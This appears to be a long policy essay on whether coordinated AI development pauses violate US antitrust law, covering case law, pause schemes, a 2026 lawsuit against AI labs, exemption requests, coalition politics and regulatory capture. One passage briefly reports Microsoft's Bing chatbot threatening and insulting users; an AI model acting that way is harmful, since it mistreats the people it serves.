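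Labs would have some arguments against automatic condemnation. Judges are reluctant to apply the per se rule to arrangements they have little experience of, and no court has yet heard a case about a joint AI pause. Judges also make exceptions where rivals must cooperate for a product to exist. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule to college sports, because teams can't play without agreeing on the size of the field and the number of players. The colleges still lost, because the Court found under the rule of reason that their limits on televised football harmed competition.

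The comparison with sport is weak for AI, because each lab can build and sell a model without its rivals' consent. It becomes stronger only if a judge accepts that the next generation of models will be too dangerous for anyone to sell unless all the labs take the same precautions.

In an older case that is closer to AI, the Justice Department sued the leading American carmakers in 1969 for conspiring to delay equipment that reduces pollution. The government alleged that the companies had used a joint research programme on exhaust fumes to avoid competing over who would introduce the equipment first. They settled without admitting guilt. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for a similar agreement about cleaning diesel exhaust. AI labs that agreed to slow down would also be agreeing not to compete over new technology, but there is a large moral difference because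 they would be delaying a dangerous technology rather than a safety technology.

The waiting-period proposal would be harder to classify if the labs adopted it by contract. It wouldn't limit sales, since customers could use each new model from the first day. The labs would restrict only their own research, and they could argue that this is nothing like closing a steel mill to cut production. But the wait is meant to delay later models. A plaintiff could say that the labs had agreed to reduce future output, and might add that customers pay for subscriptions partly because they expect the models to improve.

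### Safety as a defence

Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to consider the argument that a slowdown prevents disasters. The main obstacle is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to compete on price, so a client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. When the government sued, the society argued that competitive bidding would lead engineers to do cheap, careless work and endanger the public.

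The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition is good for the public, and judges couldn't reopen the question for one profession. The Court accepted that engineers' work affects public safety, but said that an exception for every dangerous product or service would amount to repealing the law.

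Labs could argue that, unlike the engineers, they would still compete on price and on everything else except timing. The rule of reason also allows companies to show that an agreement improves a product. A bank may get a more reliable chatbot after eight weeks of testing, and the judge could count that as a benefit to customers.

Loss of control is much harder to fit into this argument. Felstead suggests that courts might be more lenient towards AI because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who aren't party to any sale. Those risks are a strong reason to slow down, but they may weaken the defence, because the delay would mainly protect people other than the customers who lose from it. A judge who follows the engineers' case would tell the labs to take the argument to Congress.

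### Four ways to arrange a pause

The legal risk depends heavily on what the labs promise one another. The most developed scheme comes from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), which Felstead analyses in detail. It has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and adapting it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
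3. Other developers learn of the failure and also pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the capability and put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in what makes the other developers stop at the third step.

| Version | What makes rivals pause | Risk under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|
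| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, if each lab decides alone |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between the labs | High: possible condemnation per se |
| Mutual auditor | Each lab's own contract with the same auditor | Considerable, with a better case for the rule of reason |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None for obeying it |

In a voluntary slowdown, a lab that sees a rival's model fail may decide on its own to pause too, and both labs' pauses are lawful even if they begin on the same day. The Supreme Court has held that similar behaviour alone doesn't prove an agreement, because rivals often respond to the same news in the same way. The practical weakness is that labs may choose not to pause. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter asked every lab to stop training its most powerful models for six months, and as Felstead notes, no lab did.

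The law is less clear when a lab offers to pause if others do. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". Such a statement alone isn't an agreement, but if a rival replied "so will we" and both then stopped, a plaintiff could call the exchange an offer and an acceptance. The unilateral pause that Irving defends, in which a lab stops first and resumes unless others follow, carries some of the same risk if the lab announces its conditions publicly.

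A mutual auditor may not avoid the antitrust problem, even though no lab signs anything with a rival. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI each hire the same auditor and promise to pause whenever it finds a dangerous capability in anybody's model. If OpenAI's model fails, Anthropic has to stop work on similar models too. Felstead points out that one company's failure then suppresses another's output, much as a direct agreement would. An independent auditor with objective tests would at least help the labs argue for the rule of reason.

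Separate contracts have not always protected companies from antitrust liability. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent the same demands to eight film distributors in a letter that listed all eight as recipients. Nobody had proved that the distributors spoke to one another, but the Supreme Court inferred a conspiracy because each knew that the plan would work only if the others joined in. Labs that hired a common auditor would also know that their plan depended on the others taking part.

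OpenAI's charter promises that the company will "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it would need the rival's consent to assist. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argues that carrying out the promise could therefore create an illegal agreement to restrict output. OpenAI may never carry it out, because the charter is so vague about when the promise applies.

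### Why a pause that works is easy to prove

Labs can't avoid the antitrust problem by making their agreement informal, because an informal pause probably won't last. Suppose a lab gains $50 million for every week it secretly keeps training during a pause, and loses $400 million once the others find out and resume. Cheating is profitable if the lab can hide it for more than eight weeks. With inspections every four weeks, the lab could gain at most $200 million before the others caught it, so it would do better to keep its word.

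Each part of this arrangement would also be evidence in court. The inspection schedule would show what the labs had promised, the reports would show that they were monitoring one another, and the penalty for cheating would show that they considered the promise binding. Felstead calls this the real quagmire because the commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection that make a pause effective also establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

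Labs that agree to a safety pause would need to monitor each other, much as members of a price-fixing cartel do because each can gain by secretly undercutting the others. Judges are suspicious of such monitoring partly for this reason. A judge can't easily tell whether labs are monitoring a safety pause or protecting their profits, because the documents might look almost identical. The judge would have to look at the agreement's terms, such as whether the pause ends when a problem is fixed or continues for as long as the members find it convenient.

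The voluntary accord that the labs signed at the White House in September has little enforcement, which makes it less useful for safety and probably lowers the labs' legal risk. But weak enforcement doesn't make an agreement lawful, because prosecutors need to prove only that the companies made an illegal agreement, whether or not they kept it.

### The lawsuit of September 2026

On 18 September, six days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, led by Elon Musk. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other paying subscribers across the United States. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down, and that they reached this agreement largely on the day the essay appeared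 and Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed it. They say the slowdown would give subscribers less for their money.

They accept that any of the companies may slow down alone, ask Congress for regulation or ask for an antitrust exemption. But they argue that the law forbids the "shortcut" of replacing individual accountability with collective restraint. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also warns that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

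Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes an agreement that the companies allegedly made in public, though cartels normally meet in secret. The plaintiffs therefore have plenty of evidence about what the executives said. They also cite the July statement by AI company employees, which mentioned intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow" development. That statement may be their most useful document, because courts are more likely to infer an agreement when companies do something that would hurt each of them unless the others did it too, and the statement describes slowing down that way.

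The suit still has several weak points, the first being that the labs may not have made any agreement. Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed the direction of Amodei's essay, but publicly supporting a rival's idea isn't a promise to carry it out. The essay also asked the government to permit talks about slowing down, which suggests that the labs hadn't yet settled any terms. But Altman wrote that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin work, and the plaintiffs can present this as a sign that the companies meant to go ahead.

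The companies may also have a constitutional argument. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s, companies don't violate antitrust law by jointly asking the government for something, even if their aim is to harm competitors. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Antitrust and Corruption* criticises the doctrine for sharply limiting how antitrust law can deal with corrupt political practices. Much of what the executives said on 12 September supported government action, so the doctrine probably protects it, but it would not protect a private promise to delay models.

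The plaintiffs must also show that the agreement harmed them. A subscriber would have to identify an improvement that came late, or a price that stayed high, solely because of the agreement. Anthropic later decided to delay its next model by at least six weeks, but that delay may not count, because Anthropic announced it alone and the plaintiffs say they don't object to individual decisions.

The companies hadn't responded publicly when Huamani reported on the case a day after the filing, and the claims were untested. Defendants in such cases usually start by asking the judge to dismiss the suit. The judge then assumes the facts the plaintiffs allege are true and decides whether they plausibly describe an agreement. If the suit survives, the plaintiffs can demand the companies' internal messages, which could matter far more than anything the executives posted online.

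### The request for an exemption

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem in his September essay, suggesting that the government mediate discussions between the labs, or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The idea already had some support in Congress. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

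In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators with a much larger request, for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. A waiver for conversations would let labs compare test results and warn one another about dangerous faults, but each would still choose its own pace. An exemption for the slowdown would let them choose the pace together, which is the part that affects customers.

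The "moat" in the administration's phrase is business slang for whatever keeps competitors away from a profitable company. A simple agreement to pause wouldn't create one, because companies outside the agreement could carry on and catch up. The charge is more plausible if an exemption also lets the labs write common safety standards, because they could choose standards that suit their own products and that cautious customers would expect every supplier to meet.

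According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions so that they could agree to limit AI development. The two requests are compatible, though. A law could take years to pass, and a company that fears an accident before then might want permission to cooperate in the meantime. Ferguson's doubt is more persuasive when applied to a permanent exemption, since there would be little reason for one once a law set the pace of development.

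Republican senators Ted Cruz and Josh Hawley rejected the idea of an antitrust exemption for AI companies at a hearing on 15 September. Cruz accused AI executives of trying to "lock in our monopoly status", and Hawley asked whether the companies wanted to "collude together" (Mark, 2026, *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’*). David Sacks told the labs to stop pretending that the law had to change "so you can form a cartel", in a post quoted in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026).

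Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior American official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. The headline's view that competition reduces AI's risks is close to the reasoning in the engineers' case. It holds for faults that drive customers away, but as the race model shows, rivalry can increase the risks when a single accident would harm everybody.

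### What existing law and guidance allow

Rival labs can already do much safety work together. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that they have more room to cooperate than the debate about an antitrust waiver suggests, because several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models without an antitrust exemption.

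One existing protection is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress first passed in 1984 because it feared that antitrust law was discouraging joint research. Courts apply the rule of reason instead of the per se rule to companies that carry out a qualifying research contract. If the companies notify the government and later lose a case, they owe only the plaintiffs' actual losses. In the subscription example above, this would cut the damages from $720 million to $240 million. Felstead thinks the Act would probably cover joint testing methods and shared measures of reliability. The Act wouldn't cover a pause, because it excludes agreements that restrict output.

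The government could also publish guidance. In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors, in which they promised not to challenge certain harmless arrangements. These included collaborations with no more than 20 percent of a market, and research projects that had at least three independent rivals. The leading AI labs would struggle to meet either condition if they all joined the same project, so new guidelines would need a separate category for safety work. The agencies withdrew the 2000 guidelines in December 2024. Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, voted against the withdrawal, which suggests he may be more open to guidance than to an exemption.

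The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into new guidelines. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, urged them to give companies more certainty about several kinds of AI collaboration, including safety testing and common standards. A lab could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter about a plan. The department may reply that it doesn't intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it won't say. If it won't say, the lab would be worse off, because the lab would have drawn attention to a plan it still considered too risky to carry out.

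Most of the antitrust experts in a November symposium preferred guidance to an exemption. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked them whether agreements to slow the release of new capabilities needed special protection. One warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition. Another thought guidance would be easier than a statute to amend or withdraw as the technology changes. The Chamber is a business lobby that chose the experts itself, and it doesn't say how many took each side, so the experts' reasons are more useful than the fact that most of them preferred guidance.

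One contributor objected to weighing safety against competition, because antitrust officials know how to estimate an agreement's effect on prices but have no special skill in judging the chance that an AI system will escape its developers' control. If officials accept safety as a justification, other industries could ask them to accept jobs or climate policy next. The contributor also doubted that the law allows such weighing, citing the engineers' case.

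A more basic limitation for a joint pause is that guidance only describes what the government intends to do. Courts and private plaintiffs don't have to follow it, so the four subscribers could have sued even if the FTC had praised Amodei's essay.

### Exemptions and supervised talks

Only Congress can reliably stop private lawsuits. Felstead suggests amending the research Act to cover restrictions on output that are demonstrably linked to reducing a risk. The process would have to be transparent, time-limited and open to review, and only specific discoveries, such as a new dangerous capability, could trigger a pause. For example, a 60-day pause after a model learned to break into hospital networks might qualify, but a general promise to release models less often would not.

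Another legal model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about computer attacks without violating antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for information and assistance exchanged to prevent, investigate or reduce a "frontier model risk". The exemption would protect a lab that warned its rivals about a fault, but it isn't clear that a promise to stop training counts as information or assistance. The draft also lets the government ask a court to stop conduct that harms competition, so officials could intervene if safety talks led to such conduct.

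In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". They would instead give safety talks a formal structure until Washington has better leadership. An official supervising the talks can reduce the danger of collusion by stopping a conversation about test results from becoming one about release dates. But supervision doesn't change the law, and subscribers could still sue the labs if they agreed to pause.

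Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already combines supervision with legal protection. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives companies that carry them out a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate suppliers of medical equipment. Felstead says it deserves further study. Using it would require no new legislation, but it would require a president who wanted the labs to slow down. The present administration has compared the labs' request to digging a moat.

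These remedies differ most in which honest mistakes they allow. Without an exemption, labs may abandon a useful pause because their lawyers can't promise that it is legal. With a broad exemption, labs may agree to a delay that does little for safety, and customers would have no way to challenge it. A narrow exemption for sharing information avoids that problem with little downside, because every lab can still compete on speed, but for the same reason it can't end a race.

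### A law that orders the slowdown

A legal mandate solves most of the antitrust problem. If Congress required every frontier developer to wait 60 days before using a new model in research, they would be waiting because of the law, and nobody would need to prove or disprove a conspiracy. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near future. It also suits the waiting-period proposal, which Amodei intended as legislation.

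For example, in 2013 Dutch power companies planned to close five old coal plants together as part of a national energy agreement. The competition authority objected because it calculated that higher electricity bills would cost customers more than the cleaner air was worth to them. The government later achieved the closures by setting efficiency standards that the plants couldn't meet. Customers lost the same plants as they would have under the companies' plan, but public officials had made the decision and had to answer for it.

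The mandate has to leave the important decisions to those officials. In a 1980 case about California wine, state law required producers to set resale prices and made sellers follow them, but no official reviewed whether the prices were reasonable. The Supreme Court held that this violated the Sherman Act. The decision concerned state law, but it shows the legal risk if an American state told AI labs to agree on a waiting period among themselves. The state would face less risk if it set the length itself or had an agency review it.

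A mandate could still entrench the leading companies, and it may make that problem harder to correct. A private agreement binds only its members. If four labs pause, Amazon or Meta can keep working and win their customers, which makes the agreement expensive for the labs that joined. A law can bind every American developer above its threshold, including those that never wanted to slow down, so none of them can gain customers by refusing.

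Antitrust law would offer little help to rivals hurt by such a law. They could not sue the leading labs for obeying it, and the Noerr-Pennington doctrine would generally protect the labs' lobbying for it, even if the labs had hoped to weaken their competitors. The law itself would have to protect rivals, through a suitable threshold, a fixed limit on the length of each wait, or an expiry date so that Congress has to review who has gained from the rule.

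## Why groups with different aims back the same rule, and what their motives show

Antitrust law generally lets companies lobby together for a slowdown, whatever they hope to gain from it. Voters and legislators may still care about their reasons, because the people who want slower AI development have very different aims. Some fear human extinction, some fear for their jobs, and some run the companies that a law would slow down. Scholars have explained such alliances in two ways. In one, companies profit from a rule that other people support on moral grounds. In the other, everybody may be sincere, but they agree on the rule without agreeing on the reasons for it.

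### Bootleggers and Baptists

In the 1970s, the economist Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the US government and set out to teach officials how much their rules cost. To his surprise, some industry representatives feared he would succeed in getting rid of the costly rules. He explained why in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). The title refers to laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support the same laws because their legal competitors have to shut for the day.

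Stigler had already argued that industries seek regulation for profit. Yandle added moral campaigners, who give the public a good reason to support a rule that also makes somebody money. He recalled in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that by 1999 scholars had used the theory to explain matters as different as antitrust and the North American trade agreement. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a later review of the theory by a regulator, found that which moral arguments succeed can vary dramatically from one administration to the next.

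Yandle thought that officials prefer simple, uniform rules, even wasteful ones, because they want to avoid making mistakes, spending heavily on enforcement and annoying politicians. One American rule required petrochemical plants to cut emissions from every chimney by the same percentage, although a target for the whole plant would have achieved the same reduction much more cheaply. The waiting-period proposal has a similar attraction because an official can easily check whether 60 days have passed, but a model with no serious faults would have to wait as long as one that needed the time.

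The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists. The leading AI companies would then be the bootleggers, but the comparison is imperfect because Anthropic would have to obey the waiting period too, while bootleggers could keep selling on Sundays. Anthropic would profit only if the rule hurt its rivals more than it hurt Anthropic, or if a slower market let it earn more from each model.

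Yandle's theory is also easy to apply too widely, because almost every rule benefits some company. Seat belt makers gain from a law that requires seat belts, but this doesn't show that the makers caused the law or that drivers would be better off without it.

### Agreement without shared reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a less cynical kind of alliance in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). In such an agreement, people accept the same decision, and perhaps some narrow reasons for it, without agreeing on fundamental principles. Sunstein considered these agreements an important source of social stability and a way for people who disagree deeply to show one another respect.

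Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy in 2021. They hoped that people worried about present harms, such as biased software, could work with people worried about far more capable systems in the future. They thought such an agreement was suitable when a practical problem is urgent and the underlying dispute can't be resolved soon. They pointed to the scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s. These scientists agreed on concrete goals, which helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited such defences.

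Stix and Maas warned against agreements that are too vague to guide a decision. If everyone endorses "responsible AI development", they may stop discussing their differences before choosing a policy. Calls to slow down carry the same risk, because a two-week wait and a worldwide ban both count as slowing down. The waiting-period proposal is specific enough for people to find out whether they really agree.

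### What happens when lawmakers settle the details

Broad support for a rule fits both accounts, so it can't show which one is right. Supporters' reactions to changes in the rule are better evidence. If a legislature added money to its Sunday closing law so that police could arrest bootleggers, Baptists would welcome the change and bootleggers would fight it. If Yandle's theory describes AI companies, they should resist changes that keep a rule's safety benefits but remove their profit from it.

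If Sunstein's account is closer to the truth, allies will disagree about details that serve one reason for the rule but not another, even when nobody's profits are at stake. The table shows how three supporters of a 60-day wait would probably react to some of the choices lawmakers would face.

| Choice | Leading developer protecting its profits | Advocate worried about loss of control | Voter worried about jobs |
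|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt smaller developers | Opposed, if they are close rivals | In favour, if their models are well behind | Little interest |
| Let customers use the model during the wait | In favour | Willing, if the model is safe enough to sell | Opposed |
| Let each company choose its own testers | In favour | Opposed | Little interest |

Amodei's position on exemptions doesn't look like a bootlegger's. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic tries "very hard" to design proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He pointed out that many of the rules it had supported exempt developers with low revenue or low training costs, or apply only to the most advanced models.

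These exemptions are good evidence only if they help companies that could threaten Anthropic. A frontier developer gives up almost nothing by supporting an exemption for a start-up with $20 million in revenue, but exempting a well-funded challenger six months behind would be a real concession, because the challenger could catch up while the leaders waited. Amodei's November framework covers companies "at or near" the frontier, so whether it would exempt such a challenger depends on how lawmakers define "near".

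The rest of his plan fits neither account neatly. It would let customers use a new model during the wait, which suits a company with a product to sell. But it also includes liability and outside testing, which a company seeking only protection from competition would have little reason to offer.

The AI Futures Project's response shows allies disagreeing over principles. Lifland praises Amodei for publishing the plan but prefers an immediate pause, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing its lead. Lifland and Amodei could both support the 60-day wait now but oppose each other when Congress has to decide what follows it.

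### Whether one fear crowds out another

Alliances between people with different worries are harder to build if attention to one worry reduces attention to the others. In 2023, people argued publicly about whether it does. In May, more than 100 AI professors, along with company executives and other scholars, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The journal *Nature* soon published an editorial urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI was already causing harm. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, notes that extinction risk was by then being discussed in the White House and 10 Downing Street.

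Some critics also called the statement an industry ploy to advertise AI or influence regulation. Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, two doctoral students who had helped write it, replied that most of the signatories were academics who didn't work for industry. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, they also rejected the charge of distraction, because present and future harms share some causes. One is that nobody knows how to make AI systems behave exactly as intended. For example, a hospital system that was supposed to direct care to the sickest patients used past spending as a measure of need. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the system discriminated against them.

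Brauner and Chan named competition and weak accountability as another shared cause. Microsoft had rushed out its Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users. The Dutch tax authority had relied on AI risk profiles in the name of efficiency and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, pushing them into poverty. Independent audits could catch faults like these and might also detect a system that evades human control. The argument is convincing for audits but weaker for the waiting period, which would not have helped the Dutch families.

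The charge of distraction also depends on several claims about cause and effect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) criticizes one version of the charge, which holds that talk of extinction increases excitement about AI and investment in it, and so draws attention away from present harms. ChatGPT's success could instead explain both the investment and the fear. Even if talk of extinction did attract money to AI, those making the charge would still have to show that the money reduced efforts to deal with present harms.

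The best direct test comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 different people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

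People then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter. The headlines about existential risk made people more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, raising their ratings on a five-point scale by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third.

The results for immediate harms were mixed:

| What people judged about immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
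|---|---|---|
| Whether AI could cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| How likely they are (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
| How much they would matter (1 to 10) | −0.42, just short of significance after correction | +0.11, not significant |

The correction is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses. If none of the effects were real, about three tests would still pass the usual 5 percent standard by chance. Only the fall of 0.42 points supports the idea of distraction, and it disappeared when they repeated the question with more people.

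In Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment, concern about immediate harms rose after people read about existential ones. This fits the claim in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* that one worry about AI tends to reinforce another. Somebody who learns that developers can't fully control their systems has a reason to worry about both biased decisions and catastrophes. But the effect was weaker in the third experiment, so the results are better evidence that reading about existential harms doesn't distract people from immediate ones than that it makes people more concerned about them.

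People can worry about two problems at once more easily than a legislature can deal with both, because a legislature's time is limited. If a committee has ten days for hearings and spends eight on extinction, only two remain for everything else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's findings are evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they don't settle what happens to political agendas, funding and expertise. Hoes and Gilardi also measured opinions after people had read five headlines, so their experiments can't show the effect of several years of news coverage.

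### Why the public might want slower development

In a Pew poll that the R Street Institute cites, 57 percent of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high, but only 25 percent rated its benefits as high.

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) compares 400 registered American voters with 120 AI experts. Both groups judged 18 possible harms, from discrimination to an AI arms race, and said whether AI progress should slow down or pause. Voters thought the harms were more likely and more serious than the experts did, and wanted slower development. This suggests that people who see more danger want more delay, but it doesn't show which danger matters most to them.

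Other studies suggest that everyday harms matter more to the public than extinction. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to. They were most concerned about ethical problems, bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that concern about AI rises when messages mention jobs, mental health and relationships. They also found that campaigns about extinction have not led to lasting public action, and suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to imagine. Several of these researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise on policy, so they would want to know which messages succeed.

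Experts don't have one dominant fear either. Saeri and colleagues asked their 272 experts to choose the three areas that worried them most. Only 26.8 percent chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common answer, and 23.5 percent chose the centralisation of power, the second most common. A movement based on any one of these fears would leave out most of the experts who share the others.

Voters and AI companies could therefore support a slowdown for different reasons. A voter who supported the waiting period to save jobs might soon feel cheated, because employers could still replace staff with existing models. By then, the companies would have a rule they could accept, and legislators might feel they had dealt with AI.

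### How companies influence rules

Companies can do much more than lobby for or against a bill. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), interviewed American and European policy experts about how the AI industry influences American rules. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, one of them with a group, and contacted nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The experts mentioned these channels most often:

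| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer which problems and remedies officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobby officials in meetings and at events |
| Academic capture | 10 | Fund research, or provide the computing power it needs |
| Information management | 9 | Withhold information, or publish only what helps them |
| Status | 7 | Benefit from officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives |
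| Media capture | 7 | Influence the news that officials and voters read |

Only four interviewees considered donations and gifts an important channel. The counts show how many experts thought of a channel, not how well it works, but they suggest that reformers who concentrate on campaign money would miss much of the industry's influence. Wei and colleagues also cite a finding that industry employed 85 percent of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023.

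The waiting-period proposal shows how agenda-setting can work without bad intent. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days, so legislators may debate which of those is better rather than whether the wait should last nine months. Wei and colleagues heard similar concerns about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary safety commitments that experts thought could become the starting point for regulation. One former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, because this costs them little and forces competitors to catch up.

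Most of the experts feared that industry would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect market competition, and two saw little danger of it. One said that AI developers were not yet trying to build barriers to entry because they hadn't turned their models into successful businesses. The other doubted that regulation could add much of a barrier when a training run cost billions of dollars. The argument about training costs still holds, but the first no longer does, because the leading developers now sell their models on an enormous scale.

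Later research has searched news reports for attempts at influence. AIAL's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* identifies 27 patterns of corporate capture and finds 249 examples in 100 articles about the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits held between 2023 and 2025. The articles concern four major events, when lobbying was probably most intense, so the number doesn't show how common capture is in ordinary policymaking.

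According to a summary by the Longterm Wiki, the philosopher Thomas Metcalf argued in 2025 that AI safety rules are especially vulnerable to capture, and described the harms and injustices that captured rules could cause. The danger is worth taking seriously because officials often depend on developers to tell them what a model can do. It is also hard to tell whether a rule meant to prevent an unprecedented catastrophe is working, since a decade without one could follow either an effective test or a useless one.

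Metcalf's worry and the experts' fear of weak rules are compatible. A law shaped by the leading companies could burden newcomers with paperwork without requiring anything that would make the leaders' models safer.

People who complain about regulatory capture may also have something to gain. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations, especially those from companies that would benefit from no regulation. An investor in exempt or unregulated start-ups has a financial interest in this dispute, just as Anthropic does. Dismissing arguments because of self-interest would exclude nearly everyone in the industry from the debate.

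### What support for a rule reveals about a company

Suppose there are 200 AI companies. Half are sincere, meaning that they care enough about safety to give up profit for it, and half are self-interested. Now suppose a certain safety rule is also good for business, so 90 percent of the sincere companies and 60 percent of the self-interested ones support it. That gives 90 sincere supporters and 60 self-interested ones, so a company that supports the rule has a 90 in 150, or 60 percent, chance of being sincere. The chance was 50 percent before the company showed its support, so that support is weak evidence of sincerity.

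A costly act can be much stronger evidence of sincerity than support alone. If half of the 90 sincere supporters do something expensive for safety, but only 10 percent of the 60 self-interested ones do, then 45 sincere companies and 6 self-interested ones will have done so. A supporter that has taken such a step therefore has a 45 in 51, or roughly 88 percent, chance of being sincere.

The general rule is

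odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the act if sincere ÷ chance of the act if self-interested).

Supporting the rule multiplies the odds that a company is sincere by 90/60, or 1.5, and the costly act multiplies them by 50/10, or 5. An act is strong evidence only if a self-interested company would rarely do it. If 40 percent of self-interested supporters would also do it for the publicity, the final probability would be only about 65 percent. With the original numbers, a supporter that avoids the costly act has a 45 percent chance of being sincere, slightly less than before it backed the rule.

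The numbers are invented, and dividing companies into two kinds is too simple. A company can believe in a rule and profit from it, and its executives may not know which reason matters more to them. Its staff may also disagree. A more useful question would be how much profit a company will give up for safety, and under what pressure.

Critics of the July statement by AI company employees doubted the employees' sincerity because they could stop doing the work if they really thought it so dangerous. The AI Daily Brief quotes former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky's parody of their request: "Please government, stop the very work I am doing". Sinofsky has a point, but a worried employee who resigns may be replaced by someone less worried. Sincere people could reasonably stay and ask for a rule that covers everyone, so staying is weak evidence about their motives.

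Employees' private beliefs may be better evidence, because employees have less reason to state them for effect. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting from November that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. This suggests that the fear inside the companies is real, although it doesn't show that executives will act on it when doing so is expensive.

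### Anthropic's delay and its share sale

Anthropic seems to have made a sacrifice by deciding to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He says Anthropic wanted to improve the new model's alignment and protect it from theft, and that no incident forced the decision. A commenter, Roger Dearnaley, says the company also moved a significant number of researchers from improving its models' abilities to working on safety.

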